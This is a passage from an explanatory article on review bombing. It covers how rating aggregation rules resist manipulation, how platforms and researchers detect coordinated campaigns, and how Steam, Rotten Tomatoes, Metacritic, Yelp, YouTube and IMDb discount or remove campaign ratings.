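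Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) defines it as the largest share of the data that someone could replace with arbitrary values and still not push the result arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of 0, because one huge number can move it any distance. The median's is about one half, the highest possible for any rule whose result rises by a given amount when every value rises by that amount. Loh calls the measure very rough. A breakdown point of 0 makes the mean sound less safe than it is on a five-star scale, where nobody can enter a huge number and one rating lowers the invented product's mean by less than 0.0004.

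The median is hard for attackers to move because it discards most of the information in the ratings, including honest ones. A product that everyone gives five stars has the same median as one that gets five stars from 51 percent of raters and one star from the other 49 percent. Because ratings cluster near the top, a shop that displayed medians would show five stars for much of its stock. On Steam, where a review is either positive or negative, the median would show only which side had the majority.

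A trimmed mean, a compromise between the mean and the median, drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest ratings and averages the rest. It helps surprisingly little here. Trimming 10 percent from each end removes every rating below four stars before the campaign begins, so the score starts at 4.75 and excludes all the dissatisfied customers. The 1,667 attackers then make up 14 percent of the raters, more than the trimming can remove, and the score drops by half a star, as much as the ordinary mean does. Trimming 25 percent would limit the drop to 0.2 stars, but the score would start at an inflated 4.9.

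Shrinkage treats every product as if it already had some average ratings. With a prior average p, such as the mean across the whole site, and a weight C, the score is

(Cp + na)/(C + n).

With p = 4.0 and C = 100, this makes almost no difference to a product with 10,000 ratings, but it protects products with few ratings. If a product has 20 ratings with a mean of 4.5, adding 20 one-star ratings lowers its plain mean to 2.75 but lowers its shrunken score only from 4.08 to 3.64. The drawback is that new products that are unusually good or bad appear close to average until enough people have rated them. A small studio with an excellent first game would be safer from a review bomb but would find it harder to stand out.

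Recency weighting gives newer ratings more influence, for instance by counting only the last 30 days. Steam displays a 30-day score next to the lifetime score because, according to PC Gamer's *Valve tinkers with Steam user reviews*, anger on release day could keep a game's score low long after the developer had fixed the game. The rule makes campaigns much easier. With n at 300 instead of 10,000, 50 one-star ratings are enough to bring the invented product to 4.0. According to TechPowerUp, a 2017 campaign against the studio behind *Firewatch* brought the game's recent reviews down to "Mixed", although players had historically rated it "Very Positive".

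The recent score also recovers quickly, returning to 4.5 thirty days after the last attacker's rating. With 300 new ratings a month averaging 4.5, the lifetime mean would be at 4.1 after a year and would need about 13 years to get back to 4.4. But a recent score leaves out earlier ratings, which are still useful if the product hasn't changed, and it is noisier because it uses fewer ratings.

AI leaderboards compute Bradley-Terry scores from votes between pairs of answers, but this method shares a limit with the rules above. Suppose a product has 10,000 five-star and 10,000 one-star ratings. The five-star ratings may be honest and the one-star ratings from a campaign, or the other way round. The list of ratings is identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the ratings and counts everyone equally must give the same score in both, and that score will be wrong in at least one. Once the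 attackers outnumber the honest raters, any such rule that would reflect the ratings of an honest majority will reflect the attackers' ratings instead.

To do better, a platform has to weight some raters more than others, which requires information besides the ratings. Columbia Business School's *Why online reviews are mainly positive*, which describes the study of 280 million reviews, suggests giving more weight to people who review many products because their ratings are more representative. That would have reduced the influence of the one-off accounts on both sides of the fight over *The Last of Us Part II*, including those that belonged to real people.

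## How platforms and researchers detect a campaign

A platform has to detect a campaign before it can give some ratings less weight. It can look at when the ratings arrive, how they are spread over the scale, which accounts gave them and what people wrote. Each of these signals misses some campaigns and sometimes gives false alarms.

### Timing and scores

The most obvious signal is a burst of reviews. Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) looked for bursts on Amazon in *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection*. They divided each product's life into two-week periods and calculated the average number of reviews per period. A product with 260 reviews in two years averages five. They smoothed the counts into a curve, kept the peaks that rose above the product's average, and extended each peak to the busy periods on either side.

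Platforms should compare a product with its own history because 40 reviews in a fortnight may be normal for a bestseller but very strange for a product that usually gets five. But a two-week window is too coarse for many review bombs. The attack on *Kunai* and the fall in Eat First's rating each took a day. A platform that counts by the hour can react sooner, but small counts vary by chance, so it will also see more meaningless bursts. New products are harder to judge because they have no history. *Spore*, *The Last of Us Part II* and *Grand Theft Auto VI* all drew their low ratings within days of release, when a flood of ratings is normal.

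A burst of reviews can also have an innocent cause. Fei and colleagues give the example of a successful television commercial, after which many people buy a product and review it at about the same time.

A shift in the distribution of scores helps separate these cases. Customers who saw a commercial probably like the product about as much as earlier customers did, while a review bomb consists mostly of the lowest score. But a faulty product causes the same shift. Coronado-Blázquez mentions *Cyberpunk 2077*, which came out in 2020 with severe technical problems and got extremely low user scores. Three years and many updates later, its average was 7.1 out of 10.

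Platforms should compare whole rating distributions as well as averages, because low ratings from attackers and high ratings from defenders can nearly cancel out in the average, as they did with *The Last of Us Part II*.

### Accounts and texts

New accounts with a single rating are a good sign of a sock puppet attack like the one on *Kunai*, but they don't reliably show which side someone is on or whether the person is real, since both camps around *The Last of Us Part II* included many of them. These accounts are also the hardest to investigate. Most of the account signals that Fei and colleagues use, such as how similar a reviewer's texts are, require several reviews, and the researchers state that their method doesn't cover people who wrote only one.

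Fei and colleagues considered the share of an Amazon account's reviews marked as verified purchases more reliable than their other signals, because people who are paid to write reviews usually don't buy the products. But a missing mark only means that Amazon couldn't confirm the purchase, and the reviewer may have bought the product elsewhere. Playtime provides some evidence on Steam, where a furious review after ten minutes of play looks suspicious. But short playtime is expected if the complaint is that the game won't start.

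Comparing the text of reviews catches people who copy and paste. A program can count the words in two reviews and measure how much they overlap, which takes little computing power even for millions of reviews. Paid reviewers can avoid detection by rewording their reviews, and *Spotting Collective Behaviour of Online Frauds in Customer Reviews* (2019) describes a group of four who did so. The method can also flag real protesters, who may repeat a slogan word for word. According to Coronado-Blázquez, several reviews giving a 0 or a 1 to games with LGBTQ characters consisted only of the phrase "go woke, go broke". Text comparison doesn't work on star ratings submitted without a written review.

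### Classifying reviews by their text

Coronado-Blázquez tried to train a program to recognize review bombing from the words alone. He took the 52,863 reviews of the 68 games he had flagged as candidates, and proceeded as follows:

1. He labeled a review as bombing if its score was 1.0 or lower, and as normal otherwise.
2. He turned each text into a list of up to 1,000 numbers, one per word. A number is high if the word is frequent in that review and rare in the others (a standard weighting known as TF-IDF).
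3. He trained four common types of classifier on 80 percent of the reviews and tested them on the other 20 percent.

The best of the four was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats every word as a separate piece of evidence and combines their probabilities. It labeled 88 percent of the test reviews correctly. It missed 27 percent of the reviews labeled as bombing and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the rest. These figures imply that about 35 percent of the test reviews were labeled as bombing, so a program that always answered "normal" would have been right about 65 percent of the time.

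The bigger problem is that the labels are circular. Nobody checked whether any of these reviewers had coordinated, so the classifier learned to predict from a review's text whether its score was 1 or less, which is fairly ordinary sentiment analysis. Someone who gave a 0 because the game kept crashing counts as a bomber, while someone who joined a campaign and gave a 2 counts as normal, as does everyone who gave a 10 in a counter-bomb. Coronado-Blázquez takes the 27 percent of missed cases as a sign that review bombers use more complex language than other people, but it could equally be that some people who give a 0 write calmly.

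His results are more useful as a record of what people were angry about. The words that best predicted the bombing label included the names of studios such as Blizzard, words about money and refunds, and words about remakes, childhood and broken promises. Political and LGBTQ terms did not show up, which he explains by the kinds of games that dominate the PC list. This suggests that a classifier trained on these campaigns would do badly on others, since associating "refund" and "Blizzard" with bombing would not help it detect a campaign against a restaurant that charges for water. His classifier also works only on English, but two thirds of the *Overwatch 2* reviews were in Chinese. Of those, 97 percent were negative, because players in China had lost access to their accounts when Blizzard's agreement with its Chinese partner ended.

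Better labels would have to come from outside the reviews, such as from forum threads where people planned a campaign or from decisions by a platform's staff. In *Demystifying "Removed Reviews" in iOS App Store*, Wang, Wang and colleagues collected over 30 million reviews that disappeared from the pages of 33,665 popular apps in 2020. Most of the violations they identified left traces in who posted the review, what it contained or when it appeared. Their program for flagging violations reached an F1 score of 97 percent on a labeled benchmark (F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct). But the violations included offensive reviews as well as fake ones, and offensive reviews are much easier to recognize than coordinated ones.

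### Finding groups of accounts

Sometimes each review and account looks normal on its own, and only the overlap between accounts is suspicious. *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) describes three Amazon reviewers who each gave five stars to the same three pieces of software within four days and reviewed nothing else. Their reviews weren't copies of each other, and five of the nine had received only "helpful" votes from other customers.

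To find such groups, Mukherjee and colleagues listed the reviewers of every product and searched for accounts that appeared together on at least three lists. This produced 7,052 candidate groups from 53,469 reviewers. Many were coincidences, since someone who owns an iPod, an iPhone and an iPad may well review all three. So the researchers scored each group on eight signals, including how close together in time its members posted, how far their ratings departed from everyone else's, how similar their texts were and how early they reviewed a product. Their ranking method also raises a group's score if its members belong to other suspicious groups or if it reviewed products that such groups had targeted, and it recalculates all the scores until they stabilize.

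Eight employees of two online retailers labeled 2,431 of the groups for testing. Working separately, they agreed unusually well (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and judging a group was much easier than judging a single review. Text similarity best separated the fake groups from the others. However, the judges had a list of typical signs of fake reviews, such as reviews posted close together in time, and the program measured some of the same signs. They were free to ignore the list, but the match between their labels and the program's signals is partly a result of the study's design, much as it is in the Metacritic study.

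The search for shared products becomes very slow if accounts need only one or two products in common, and it doesn't account for when people posted. It handles overlapping groups poorly and tends to find small, tight ones, whereas a review bomb is usually a large, loose crowd that rates one product once. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that people who work together only once are hard to detect from their collective behaviour.

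Fei and colleagues changed what counts as a link by connecting accounts that appeared in the same burst. Their program starts with each account's share of verified purchases, then spreads suspicion along the links, assuming that the accounts in a burst are either mostly fake or mostly genuine. That is plausible for a batch of paid reviews, but it would be wrong for *The Last of Us Part II*, where attackers, defenders and people who simply had an opinion all appeared in the same burst. *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2016), which had a co-author at the Chinese review site Dianping, added the timing of accounts' own activity.

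A more recent method first looks for distortion in a product's score and only then examines which accounts rated it. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, assume that a campaign reuses a limited number of accounts on many products. They also assume that the platform can recognize these accounts each time and has a reliable record of how people normally rate each product.

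Their program first divides a product's ratings into blocks and compares each block with the product's usual distribution. It uses the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average number of stars by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If six ratings in a block of 30 went from four stars to five, for instance, the distance would be 6/30, or 0.2. Small blocks never match the usual distribution exactly, even when everyone is honest, so the program subtracts the distance that chance alone would produce:

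d = (distance from the usual distribution) − (distance expected by chance).

Without that correction, every account would look more suspicious the more it rated. With it, d averages zero for honest blocks as long as the usual distribution is right. The program then scores each account by adding up, for every rating the account gave, the d of the block that rating falls in. Honest accounts rate in both normal and abnormal blocks, so the positive and negative values tend to cancel out, whereas accounts in a campaign repeatedly rate in blocks where the ratings are distorted.

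Guo and colleagues tested this on real reviews of home and kitchen products from Amazon with planted attacks. For each product, the first 120 reviews served as the record of normal ratings. In a later block of 30, they changed six ratings below five stars to five stars and assigned them to invented accounts. They measured success by ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other account, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. With the same attack throughout, the result depended on how often the campaign used each account:

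| Products rated by each campaign account | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.626 |
| 8 | 0.706 |
| 16 | 0.797 |

These figures don't show that the method beats simpler ones. Counting an account's reviews gave a ROC-AUC of almost 1 from the second row on, because few real customers had reviewed several of the products in the test. Guo and colleagues therefore also gave each planted account a twin with the same eight reviews at the same times, scored on the untouched data. Counting couldn't distinguish the planted accounts from their twins, while their method reached 0.744. It reached 0.909 when the planted ratings pushed scores towards both ends of the scale and left the average unchanged. In a test with two kinds of planted campaign, combining the method with a measure of which accounts repeatedly rated the same products together gave 0.874, against 0.750 for the better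 of the two measures alone.

One test in the paper mixed the planted accounts with about 1.68 million real ones. An investigator working down the paper's list would have had to check 5,144 accounts to find half of the planted ones, compared with 907 if the accounts were sorted by number of reviews. The comparison favors sorting by review count because each planted account had eight reviews, which is unusual in that population. Even so, this test is the closest in the paper to what a platform would do.

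Two other results suggest caution in using this method on a live site. Even without an attack, changes in tastes and products over time made later blocks of real ratings differ from the early ones by 0.104 more than chance would predict, while the main planted attack added only 0.076 on average. In a test restricted to products with many ratings below five stars, a small attack made the planted accounts look less suspicious than their honest twins. Those blocks had lower ratings than usual, so the first few fake five-star ratings brought them closer to normal.

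The first row of the table matters most for review bombs, since most participants use their accounts once for the campaign. The program can still detect that the ratings have changed, but it can't identify which accounts belonged to the campaign. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude one-off attacks and disposable accounts from the scope of their method.

### Rare campaigns and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if campaigns are rare. Suppose a platform checks every product once a day, and 50 of 100,000 checks involve a campaign. A detector that catches 90 percent of campaigns and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other checks would find 45 campaigns and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 4 percent of its alerts would be real.

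If the platform automatically removed ratings after every alert, more than 95 percent of the removals would affect products that nobody had attacked, many of which would have received honest complaints. Amazon's temporary deletion of the *Spore* reviews shows how customers may react to that. A person reviewing an alert can find evidence outside the ratings, such as a news story from the same morning, a forum post asking people to join in, or a broken update. This is why Steam staff decide whether to exclude the ratings in a flagged surge.

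At ten minutes per alert, human reviewers on this imaginary platform would need about 174 hours to find its 45 campaigns. If the platform raised the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of ordinary days and still caught 90 percent of campaigns, there would be about 100 false alarms, and nearly a third of the alerts would be real. In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more campaigns, especially small ones against small studios and restaurants. Combining signals also helps. If a second test wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary days, independently of the first, only about 10 of the 1,000 false alarms would remain. The actual reduction would be smaller because the same event can trigger both tests. For example, a game update that deletes players' saved progress brings both a burst of reviews and a fall in the score.

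Outsiders mostly don't know the real error rates. Yelp, for example, treats its filter as a trade secret, so Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, in *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, had to infer how it might work from the reviews it had filtered. Secrecy makes the filter harder to evade, but it also makes it hard for a business to find out whether honest reviews have been removed.

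### Ordinary people and machine-written reviews

Most of these signals were designed to catch people who run many accounts or are paid for many reviews. The people who rated down *Helldivers 2* had bought the game, and many had presumably played it for a long time. They used their own accounts, wrote their own complaints, and had no reason to rate other products as a group. Signals based on new accounts, missing purchases, copied texts or repeated cooperation would miss nearly all of them.

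The burst and the shift in scores remain, and in that case both were obvious. But they would have looked much the same if 200,000 players had independently read the news and become angry. A platform may not need to distinguish coordinated complaints from independent ones. If it wants its score to reflect how satisfied buyers are, both kinds may deserve the same treatment when they come from real buyers. To enforce a rule against organized voting, however, it needs evidence of the organizing, which is on Reddit or Discord and not in the ratings.

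Language models mainly weaken detection based on review text. Paid reviewers used to copy from themselves and each other because writing a hundred different reviews took time, but a chatbot can now write them in minutes. Coronado-Blázquez expects language models both to help detect fake reviews and to produce convincing ones in large numbers. Machine-written text is also weak evidence that an opinion is fake, since some of the people who used a chatbot to write their zero-point reviews of *Grand Theft Auto VI* may have sincerely held the opinions they posted.

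The farming game *Starsand Island*, which launched on Steam on 11 February 2026, shows what investigators can still see. PC Gamer's *'Please let us focus on making our game in peace' developer says* (2026) describes how a content creator noticed a run of positive reviews that had appeared within 30 minutes and soon posted a list of about 100 suspected bot accounts. Many of the accounts had a similar Steam level, three to five hours of playtime and the same recently played games. Some of the reviews were oddly worded ("The scenery is so Chinese!"), and PC Gamer considered them clearly written by AI. Odd reviews are common on Steam, however, so the timing and the similarities between accounts are better evidence. A simple minimum of an hour or two of playtime would not have filtered out these accounts.

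Nobody has proved who was behind the reviews. The developer, Seed Sparkle Lab, was an obvious suspect because players were already complaining about its anti-cheat software, missing game keys for backers, and expensive extra content. It denied responsibility and wondered whether someone was using excessive praise as an attack. It also pointed out that this would be expensive, since reviewers have to buy the game, and claimed that some accounts had asked for refunds after posting. PC Gamer found no refund notices on the positive reviews that were still up. An overeager marketing contractor would also fit the evidence.

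The effect on the score was probably small. The game had just over 1,700 reviews, 91 percent of them positive, and removing 100 positive ones would leave it at about 90.4 percent. The accusation of cheating may have hurt the developer more than the reviews helped. That makes it risky for a platform to punish a product that benefits from fake praise, because a competitor could buy the praise to get the product punished.

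### The delay before filters act

Detection also takes time, and fake reviews can affect a product until the platform removes them. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) measured this in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, using 58 million reviews of the 40,570 apps that appeared among the top 1,500 in China's App Store at least once between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple eventually filtered out about 10 percent of the reviews, and the researchers classified 86 percent of those, roughly 5 million, as manipulated.

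A doubling of an app's fake five-star reviews was associated with an 11.1 percent improvement in its ranking, or 82 places, within a week of posting. Surprisingly, a doubling of fake *one-star* reviews was also associated with an improvement, of 9.2 percent, or 68 places. The effects turned negative after about a month as Apple removed the reviews, and the full correction could take up to six months.

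In Gu and colleagues' data, fake positive reviews read much like genuine ones, and fake negative reviews were easier to tell apart. They suggest that users recognized the negative fakes and ignored them, while the extra reviews made the app more visible. A simpler explanation may be that, if the fake accounts had to download an app to rate it, those downloads alone could have raised its rank. The results come from 2018 and 2019, before people could use chatbots to write believable complaints, so fake negative reviews may be harder to spot today. The study also doesn't cover fakes that Apple never caught.

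Its one-star result shouldn't be applied directly to public review bombs, where the reviewers are often real customers with a complaint that other buyers may share. The delay matters more for review bombs. The disputes over *Helldivers 2* and Eat First's water charge both peaked within days, so a filter that takes a month to remove reviews would have done so long after either dispute was over.

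## How platforms discount or remove campaign ratings

Some platforms decide what to do with a campaign's ratings after they detect it. Others set rules in advance that make campaigns harder to run. A good rule of either kind takes a lot of money, time or influence from attackers and very little from honest raters. Most current rules nearly meet this standard against sock puppets and people who aren't customers, but they do worse when the campaigners are real customers.

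### Limits on who can rate, and when

Anyone who has launched a game through Steam can review it, even on a free weekend or with a relative's copy. However, according to the Steamworks Documentation, only reviews from accounts that bought the game on Steam count towards its score. People who don't own the game must therefore buy it there to lower its score. In the earlier example of a game with 10,000 reviews, 95 percent of them positive, it took 3,572 new negative reviews to reach "Mixed". At $30 each, that many copies would cost about $107,000, though the buyers could ask for refunds afterwards. The rule also excludes honest reviews from people who got the game elsewhere, for instance by backing it on a crowdfunding site, although their reviews still appear on the page.

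A purchase check can't block ratings from people who already own the game. In 2019, players who had bought the older *Borderlands* games years earlier could rate them down without spending any more money.

Platforms can't check for a purchase when a game is free. *Highguard*, a free online shooter, annoyed many people by taking the final slot at the 2025 Game Awards, which usually goes to a more eagerly awaited game. PCGamesN's *Highguard's rocky release proves that Steam reviews aren't fit for purpose* describes how the game's rating collapsed within minutes of launch, before anyone could have played it properly, and later climbed to "Mixed". On the first day, 78 percent of reviews from players with more than five hours in the game were positive, and this rose to 85 percent over the first week. People who dislike a game rarely play it for five hours, so these figures don't quite support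 PCGamesN's conclusion that the game is good. But the speed of the collapse does suggest that many early reviewers had made up their minds beforehand.

Rotten Tomatoes used to let people comment on a film before it opened and say whether they wanted to see it. In early 2019, hostile users flooded the page for *Captain Marvel*, whose star, Brie Larson, had criticized how many of the journalists covering films were white men. In February the site stopped accepting comments before a film's release and stopped showing the percentage of users who wanted to see it. Honest users lost very little, since hardly anyone has seen a film before it opens. But people who wanted to rate *Captain Marvel* down only had to wait until it opened in March, when its audience score was low.

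The site then introduced verified ratings. It confirms ticket purchases through the ticket seller Fandango and cinema chains such as AMC, Regal and Cinemark, and bases its main audience score on people with a confirmed ticket. Someone who hasn't seen a film must now buy a ticket to affect that score. However, the score also excludes people who pay cash at a small cinema or wait to stream the film. It is probably also biased upward, because early ticket buyers mostly expect to like the film.

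Metacritic doesn't sell games, so it can't easily check who owns one. In July 2020, after the fight over *The Last of Us Part II*, it began making users wait 36 hours after a game's release before rating it, and displayed a request that they spend some time playing first. The delay blocks ratings from people who can't have played for long, but it also leaves the earliest buyers without user scores. It does little to stop people who are willing to wait. The low scores for *The Last of Us Part II* came mainly over the first four to six days, so the delay would have blocked only some of them.

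### Steam's histograms

In 2017, fans who wanted Valve to continue its *Half-Life* series gave negative reviews to *Dota 2*, another Valve game. That September, Valve responded to review bombing by adding a histogram to every game's page. It shows positive and negative reviews over the game's lifetime, and users can click on a period to see a sample of its reviews.

Alden Kroll of Valve said the company had considered stronger measures, including removing the score, calculating it differently and temporarily locking reviews, Game Developer reported. In his full post, which a member of a games forum copied into AN4RCHID's thread *review bombing*, Kroll wrote that players had asked for a score and would still want one. He said that counting only very recent reviews would make every game's score less stable, and that a lock would work like a stock exchange's pause in trading when prices behave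 strangely but would stop players from voicing their opinions.

Valve had also compared the weekly share of positive reviews before and after past review bombs. It found that the share usually returned to about its earlier level, so later buyers were often as happy as earlier ones. When the score didn't recover fully, Valve concluded that the complaint had affected later buyers. Whether the developer had given in to the protest seemed to make little difference to the score.

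Megan Fox, the developer of *Spartan Fist*, objected that this recovery depends on a game continuing to sell. PC Gamer's *Valve aims to combat Steam review bombing with new 'histogram' charts* quotes her as saying that older games with few new buyers would keep their lowered scores. She and Kroll can both be right, because new reviews may return to normal at once while the lifetime score takes years to recover. Suppose a game has 1,000 reviews, 90 percent positive, and a campaign adds 500 negative ones. The score falls to 60 percent. If new reviews are again 90 percent positive, the game needs 750 of them to get back to 70 percent and the "Mostly Positive" label. That takes less than four months at 200 new reviews a month, but more than six years at ten a month.

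The histogram leaves honest ratings in place, but it helps only buyers who look at it. Valve may also have preferred it because it avoided having to judge protests. PC Gamer's *Steam's review bombing graph may only encourage review bombing* pointed out that Valve would be declaring a protest illegitimate if it locked reviews, and siding with the protesters if it then lifted the lock by hand. Valve would have to hire people to decide which reasons for a bad review were good ones, which the columnist thought was too messy for a company that liked to automate things.

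### Exclusion windows

A year and a half later, Valve gave a team exactly that job. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* reproduces the announcement from March 2019. The procedure works as follows:

1. A program watches every game on Steam for unusual review activity, in close to real time. It doesn't try to find out why the activity is unusual.
2. The program alerts a team at Valve, whose members look through reviews and community discussions to find the cause.
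3. The team decides whether the surge is off-topic, meaning that its subject is unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game. If so, the team marks the period and notifies the developer.
4. Steam leaves every review from that period out of the score, including positive reviews and reviews about something else.
5. The reviews stay on the page, with a notice about the exclusion. Users can change a setting to see scores that include everything.

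When Valve ran the program on Steam's entire review history, off-topic review bombs explained only a few of the unusual periods, so the human check is essential. Valve decided not to apply the rule to past campaigns.

Most of the harm from the fourth step falls on honest reviewers. Valve admitted this and said its staff couldn't read every review. It argued that the score would stay accurate because review bombs are short. That is plausible for an established game. If a game with 10,000 reviews gets 300 a month, a four-day window removes about 40 ordinary ones, too few to noticeably change the score. But for a game in its first week, the same window might contain most of its reviews. A window could also remove deserved criticism. If a studio released a broken update in the same week that its director insulted players, a window meant to remove reviews about the insult would also remove complaints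 about the update.

Valve first used the system in April 2019, against the protest over *Borderlands 3*'s exclusive deal with the Epic Games Store. *Borderlands 2* had received 3,028 negative reviews in seven days, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Valve finally tackles review bombing as Borderlands 2 attacked over Epic exclusivity*. GamesRadar's *Steam counters Borderlands 1 and 2 review bombing using Valve's “off-topic” filter* reported that the flagged period ran from 3 to 6 April and that Steam had excluded more than 4,000 reviews of *Borderlands 2*.

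GameRevolution's *Borderlands 2 review bombing is being addressed by Valve* reports that about 2,000 of the excluded reviews were positive. These figures come from different counts, but they suggest around two in five reviews that week were positive. Many were probably responses to the protesters, so excluding them also kept a counter-bomb from inflating the score. That is an advantage over deleting only the attackers' ratings, as Metacritic did with *AI: The Somnium Files*.

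Gamereactor's *Valve counters off-topic Borderlands review bombing on Steam* reported that switching off Steam's off-topic review filter lowered the rating of *Borderlands 2* to "Mixed" and the recent reviews of *Borderlands: The Pre-Sequel* to "Mostly Negative".

Valve had a commercial interest in this dispute, because players were protesting against a game leaving its store for a competitor's. When *Metro Exodus* moved to Epic earlier that year, Valve complained publicly that this was bad for Steam's customers, who then rated down the older *Metro* games. Techdirt's *Game Exclusivity Wars Are Upon Us* raised the suspicion that Valve was letting such protests run on purpose. But Valve discounted the *Borderlands* protest, and it did the same in May 2019, when Epic bought the studio that makes *Rocket League*. Both protests favored Valve's own store, so these decisions count against that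 suspicion. Valve also needs publishers to keep selling games on Steam, though, so it wasn't acting purely against its interests.

*Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (Rock Paper Shotgun, 2020) reports that Valve intervened 44 times in 2019, or about once a week after the system began. Steam has tens of thousands of games, so that rate doesn't suggest that Valve used exclusion windows casually.

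Steam treats a single off-topic review differently. Moderators can flag it, which makes it less visible, but the Steamworks Documentation states that it still counts towards the score. Steam therefore excludes a negative review prompted by a developer's politics only when enough other players post similar ones. This makes practical sense, since a few irrelevant reviews barely move a score.

Valve introduced its separate language scores in August 2025, as GamingOnLinux's *Valve announce language specific user review scores for Steam games* (2025) reported. PCGamesN's *Valve changes how Steam's user reviews work, seemingly to counter review bombing* connected the change to a campaign against *Baldur's Gate 3*. The 
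players involved, most of them Chinese, were angry that *Black Myth: Wukong* had lost a major award to *Astro Bot*. *Astro Bot* isn't on Steam, so they rated down *Baldur's Gate 3*, whose director had announced the winner. Language scores would confine most of such a campaign to the Chinese score, but PCGamesN noted that campaigners could start writing in English.

A separate ranking system moves jokes and one-word reviews further down the page. According to heise's *Steam*, it has no effect on the score.

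### The positive surge for *Assassin's Creed Unity*

In April 2019, a fire badly damaged Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. The game company Ubisoft pledged money for the restoration and used its own store to give away *Assassin's Creed Unity*, which contains a detailed model of the cathedral. Players on Steam responded with a wave of positive reviews, and Valve had to decide whether to exclude them.

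Valve explained its reasoning a few weeks later in *Positive "Review Bombs"*. The number of players had risen along with the number of reviews, as happens after a sale or a big update. That isn't typical of an off-topic review bomb, although Valve had seen some negative ones with the same pattern. Its staff then read many of the reviews. Some mentioned Notre-Dame or the giveaway, but most looked like ordinary reviews from new or returning players. The game had launched in poor technical shape in 2014, and Ubisoft had improved it since.

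Even if this was a review bomb, Valve wasn't sure that it was off-topic. The company's usual test is whether ordinary customers are better served by a score that includes the reviews or one that leaves them out. Valve said that news about a developer's political convictions matters to some customers, but it wouldn't feel confident counting reviews prompted by that news by default. It thought reviews should count if they were prompted by a company laying off the team that maintains an online game, because buyers should know about the layoffs. The *Unity* reviews were harder to classify. The game might have become more valuable to players because it now contained the best virtual copy of the undamaged cathedral, but the reviewers might also have just been grateful to Ubisoft.

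The surge had raised the lifetime score from 59.7 to 61 percent. Steam labels both scores "Mixed", so excluding the reviews would not have changed how prominently it showed the game. Valve admitted it wasn't sure what to do and left the reviews in. Game Developer's *Valve wasn't 'really sure what to do'* contrasted this with the *Borderlands* protest, where Valve thought the complaint had little to do with the games.

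The decision was defensible, but partly because the game already had many reviews. A similar wave of sympathy could have raised a small game with a hundred reviews by several rating labels, and Valve would then have had to decide whether the new reviews were relevant. Positive reviews can also be a protest. In May 2024, after Microsoft closed the studio Tango Gameworks, players posted positive reviews of *Hi-Fi Rush* and the studio's other games. Those reviews may have been sincere, but buyers learn no more about a game from anger at Microsoft than from anger at Epic.

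### Deleting, freezing and hiding ratings

Some platforms delete campaign ratings. In 2021, Google removed roughly 100,000 protest reviews of the trading app Robinhood, as Wirzburger (2026) recounts in *What Review Bombing Tells Us About the Future of Dissent*. Some of the reviewers had probably never used the app, but a customer who couldn't buy a stock had a complaint about its main function. Deleting the reviews also kept readers from judging them for themselves, which an exclusion window would have allowed. The deletion helped Robinhood only briefly, because people posted new one-star reviews.

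Metacritic also removed more than 6,000 negative ratings of the game *Death Stranding* in December 2019, and the game's user score rose sharply.

When a local business is in the news and its reviews surge, the review site Yelp puts an alert on the business's page and can stop accepting new reviews while its staff sort through the existing ones. Yelp removes reviews that don't describe the reviewer's own experience as a customer. In 2016, after police identified a suspect in bombings in New York and New Jersey, many people reviewed his family's restaurant, often joking that the chicken was "the bomb". Yelp removed the reviews that weren't based on first-hand experience.

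Pausing reviews suits small restaurants fairly well. Eat First's Google rating collapsed within a day, so a pause in the first few hours could have prevented most of the damage. Diners who ate there that week would have had to wait to post their reviews, but a restaurant that gets a few reviews a week doesn't lose much useful information in a few days. A pause also stops defenders from posting, which makes a counter-campaign less likely.

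Yelp's standard is easier to apply than Valve's because it concerns what the reviewer did rather than what the complaint is about. But it can remove information that other diners might find useful. Someone who had never eaten at Eat First could still report correctly that it charged customers for their own water.

Moderators can also remove too few reviews. HotHardware's *Steam Under Fire As Game Devs Report Rising Hate Speech* describes complaints that Steam leaves abusive reviews up. Natalie Lawhead, the developer of *Blue Suburbia*, reported an antisemitic review that also mocked an allegation of sexual assault she had made. Moderators first cleared it, and removed it only after other people had reported it too. A second review, which called her a liar, stayed up until she reached a Valve employee directly. Valve said it couldn't verify statements in reviews and didn't moderate them for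 accuracy. Exclusion windows don't help in cases like hers, because they target surges of reviews and she was dealing with two.

In 2018, viewers made YouTube's own end-of-year video the most disliked on the site. In November 2021, YouTube stopped showing the public how many dislikes any video had, though the button still works and creators can see the counts for their own videos. YouTube said it had found in an experiment that people attacked videos with dislikes less often when they couldn't see the count. That is plausible, since watching the number rise was part of the point. But every viewer lost the count, including those who used it to recognize a misleading repair guide or a scam. Some browser extensions estimate the missing counts, with limited accuracy.

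### IMDb's undisclosed formula

IMDb accepts votes from anyone with an account and publishes a weighted average, in which some votes count more than others. It may change the weighting when it detects unusual voting. The company keeps the details secret so that people can't exploit them.

Secrecy makes planning harder for attackers, who don't know which accounts will count or how many votes they need. It also prevents honest voters from finding out whether their votes matter, and outsiders from checking whether the formula works. IMDb's secret formula didn't protect the rating of *Gunday*. With 91 percent of the votes at one star, the plain mean had to be between 1.1 and 1.8, depending on the remaining votes, and IMDb displayed 1.4. In principle, a formula could have given most of those one-star votes almost no weight, but it would then also have given a respectable score to a film that nearly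 everyone sincerely hated.

### Whether protest belongs in a score

Wirzburger thinks platforms have used these rules to suppress dissent. He argues that a platform can't decide for its users which facts about a product matter, because people can't separate what they buy from what they believe as citizens. One person enjoys a shirt regardless of who made it, and another won't wear it because of how the factory treats its workers.

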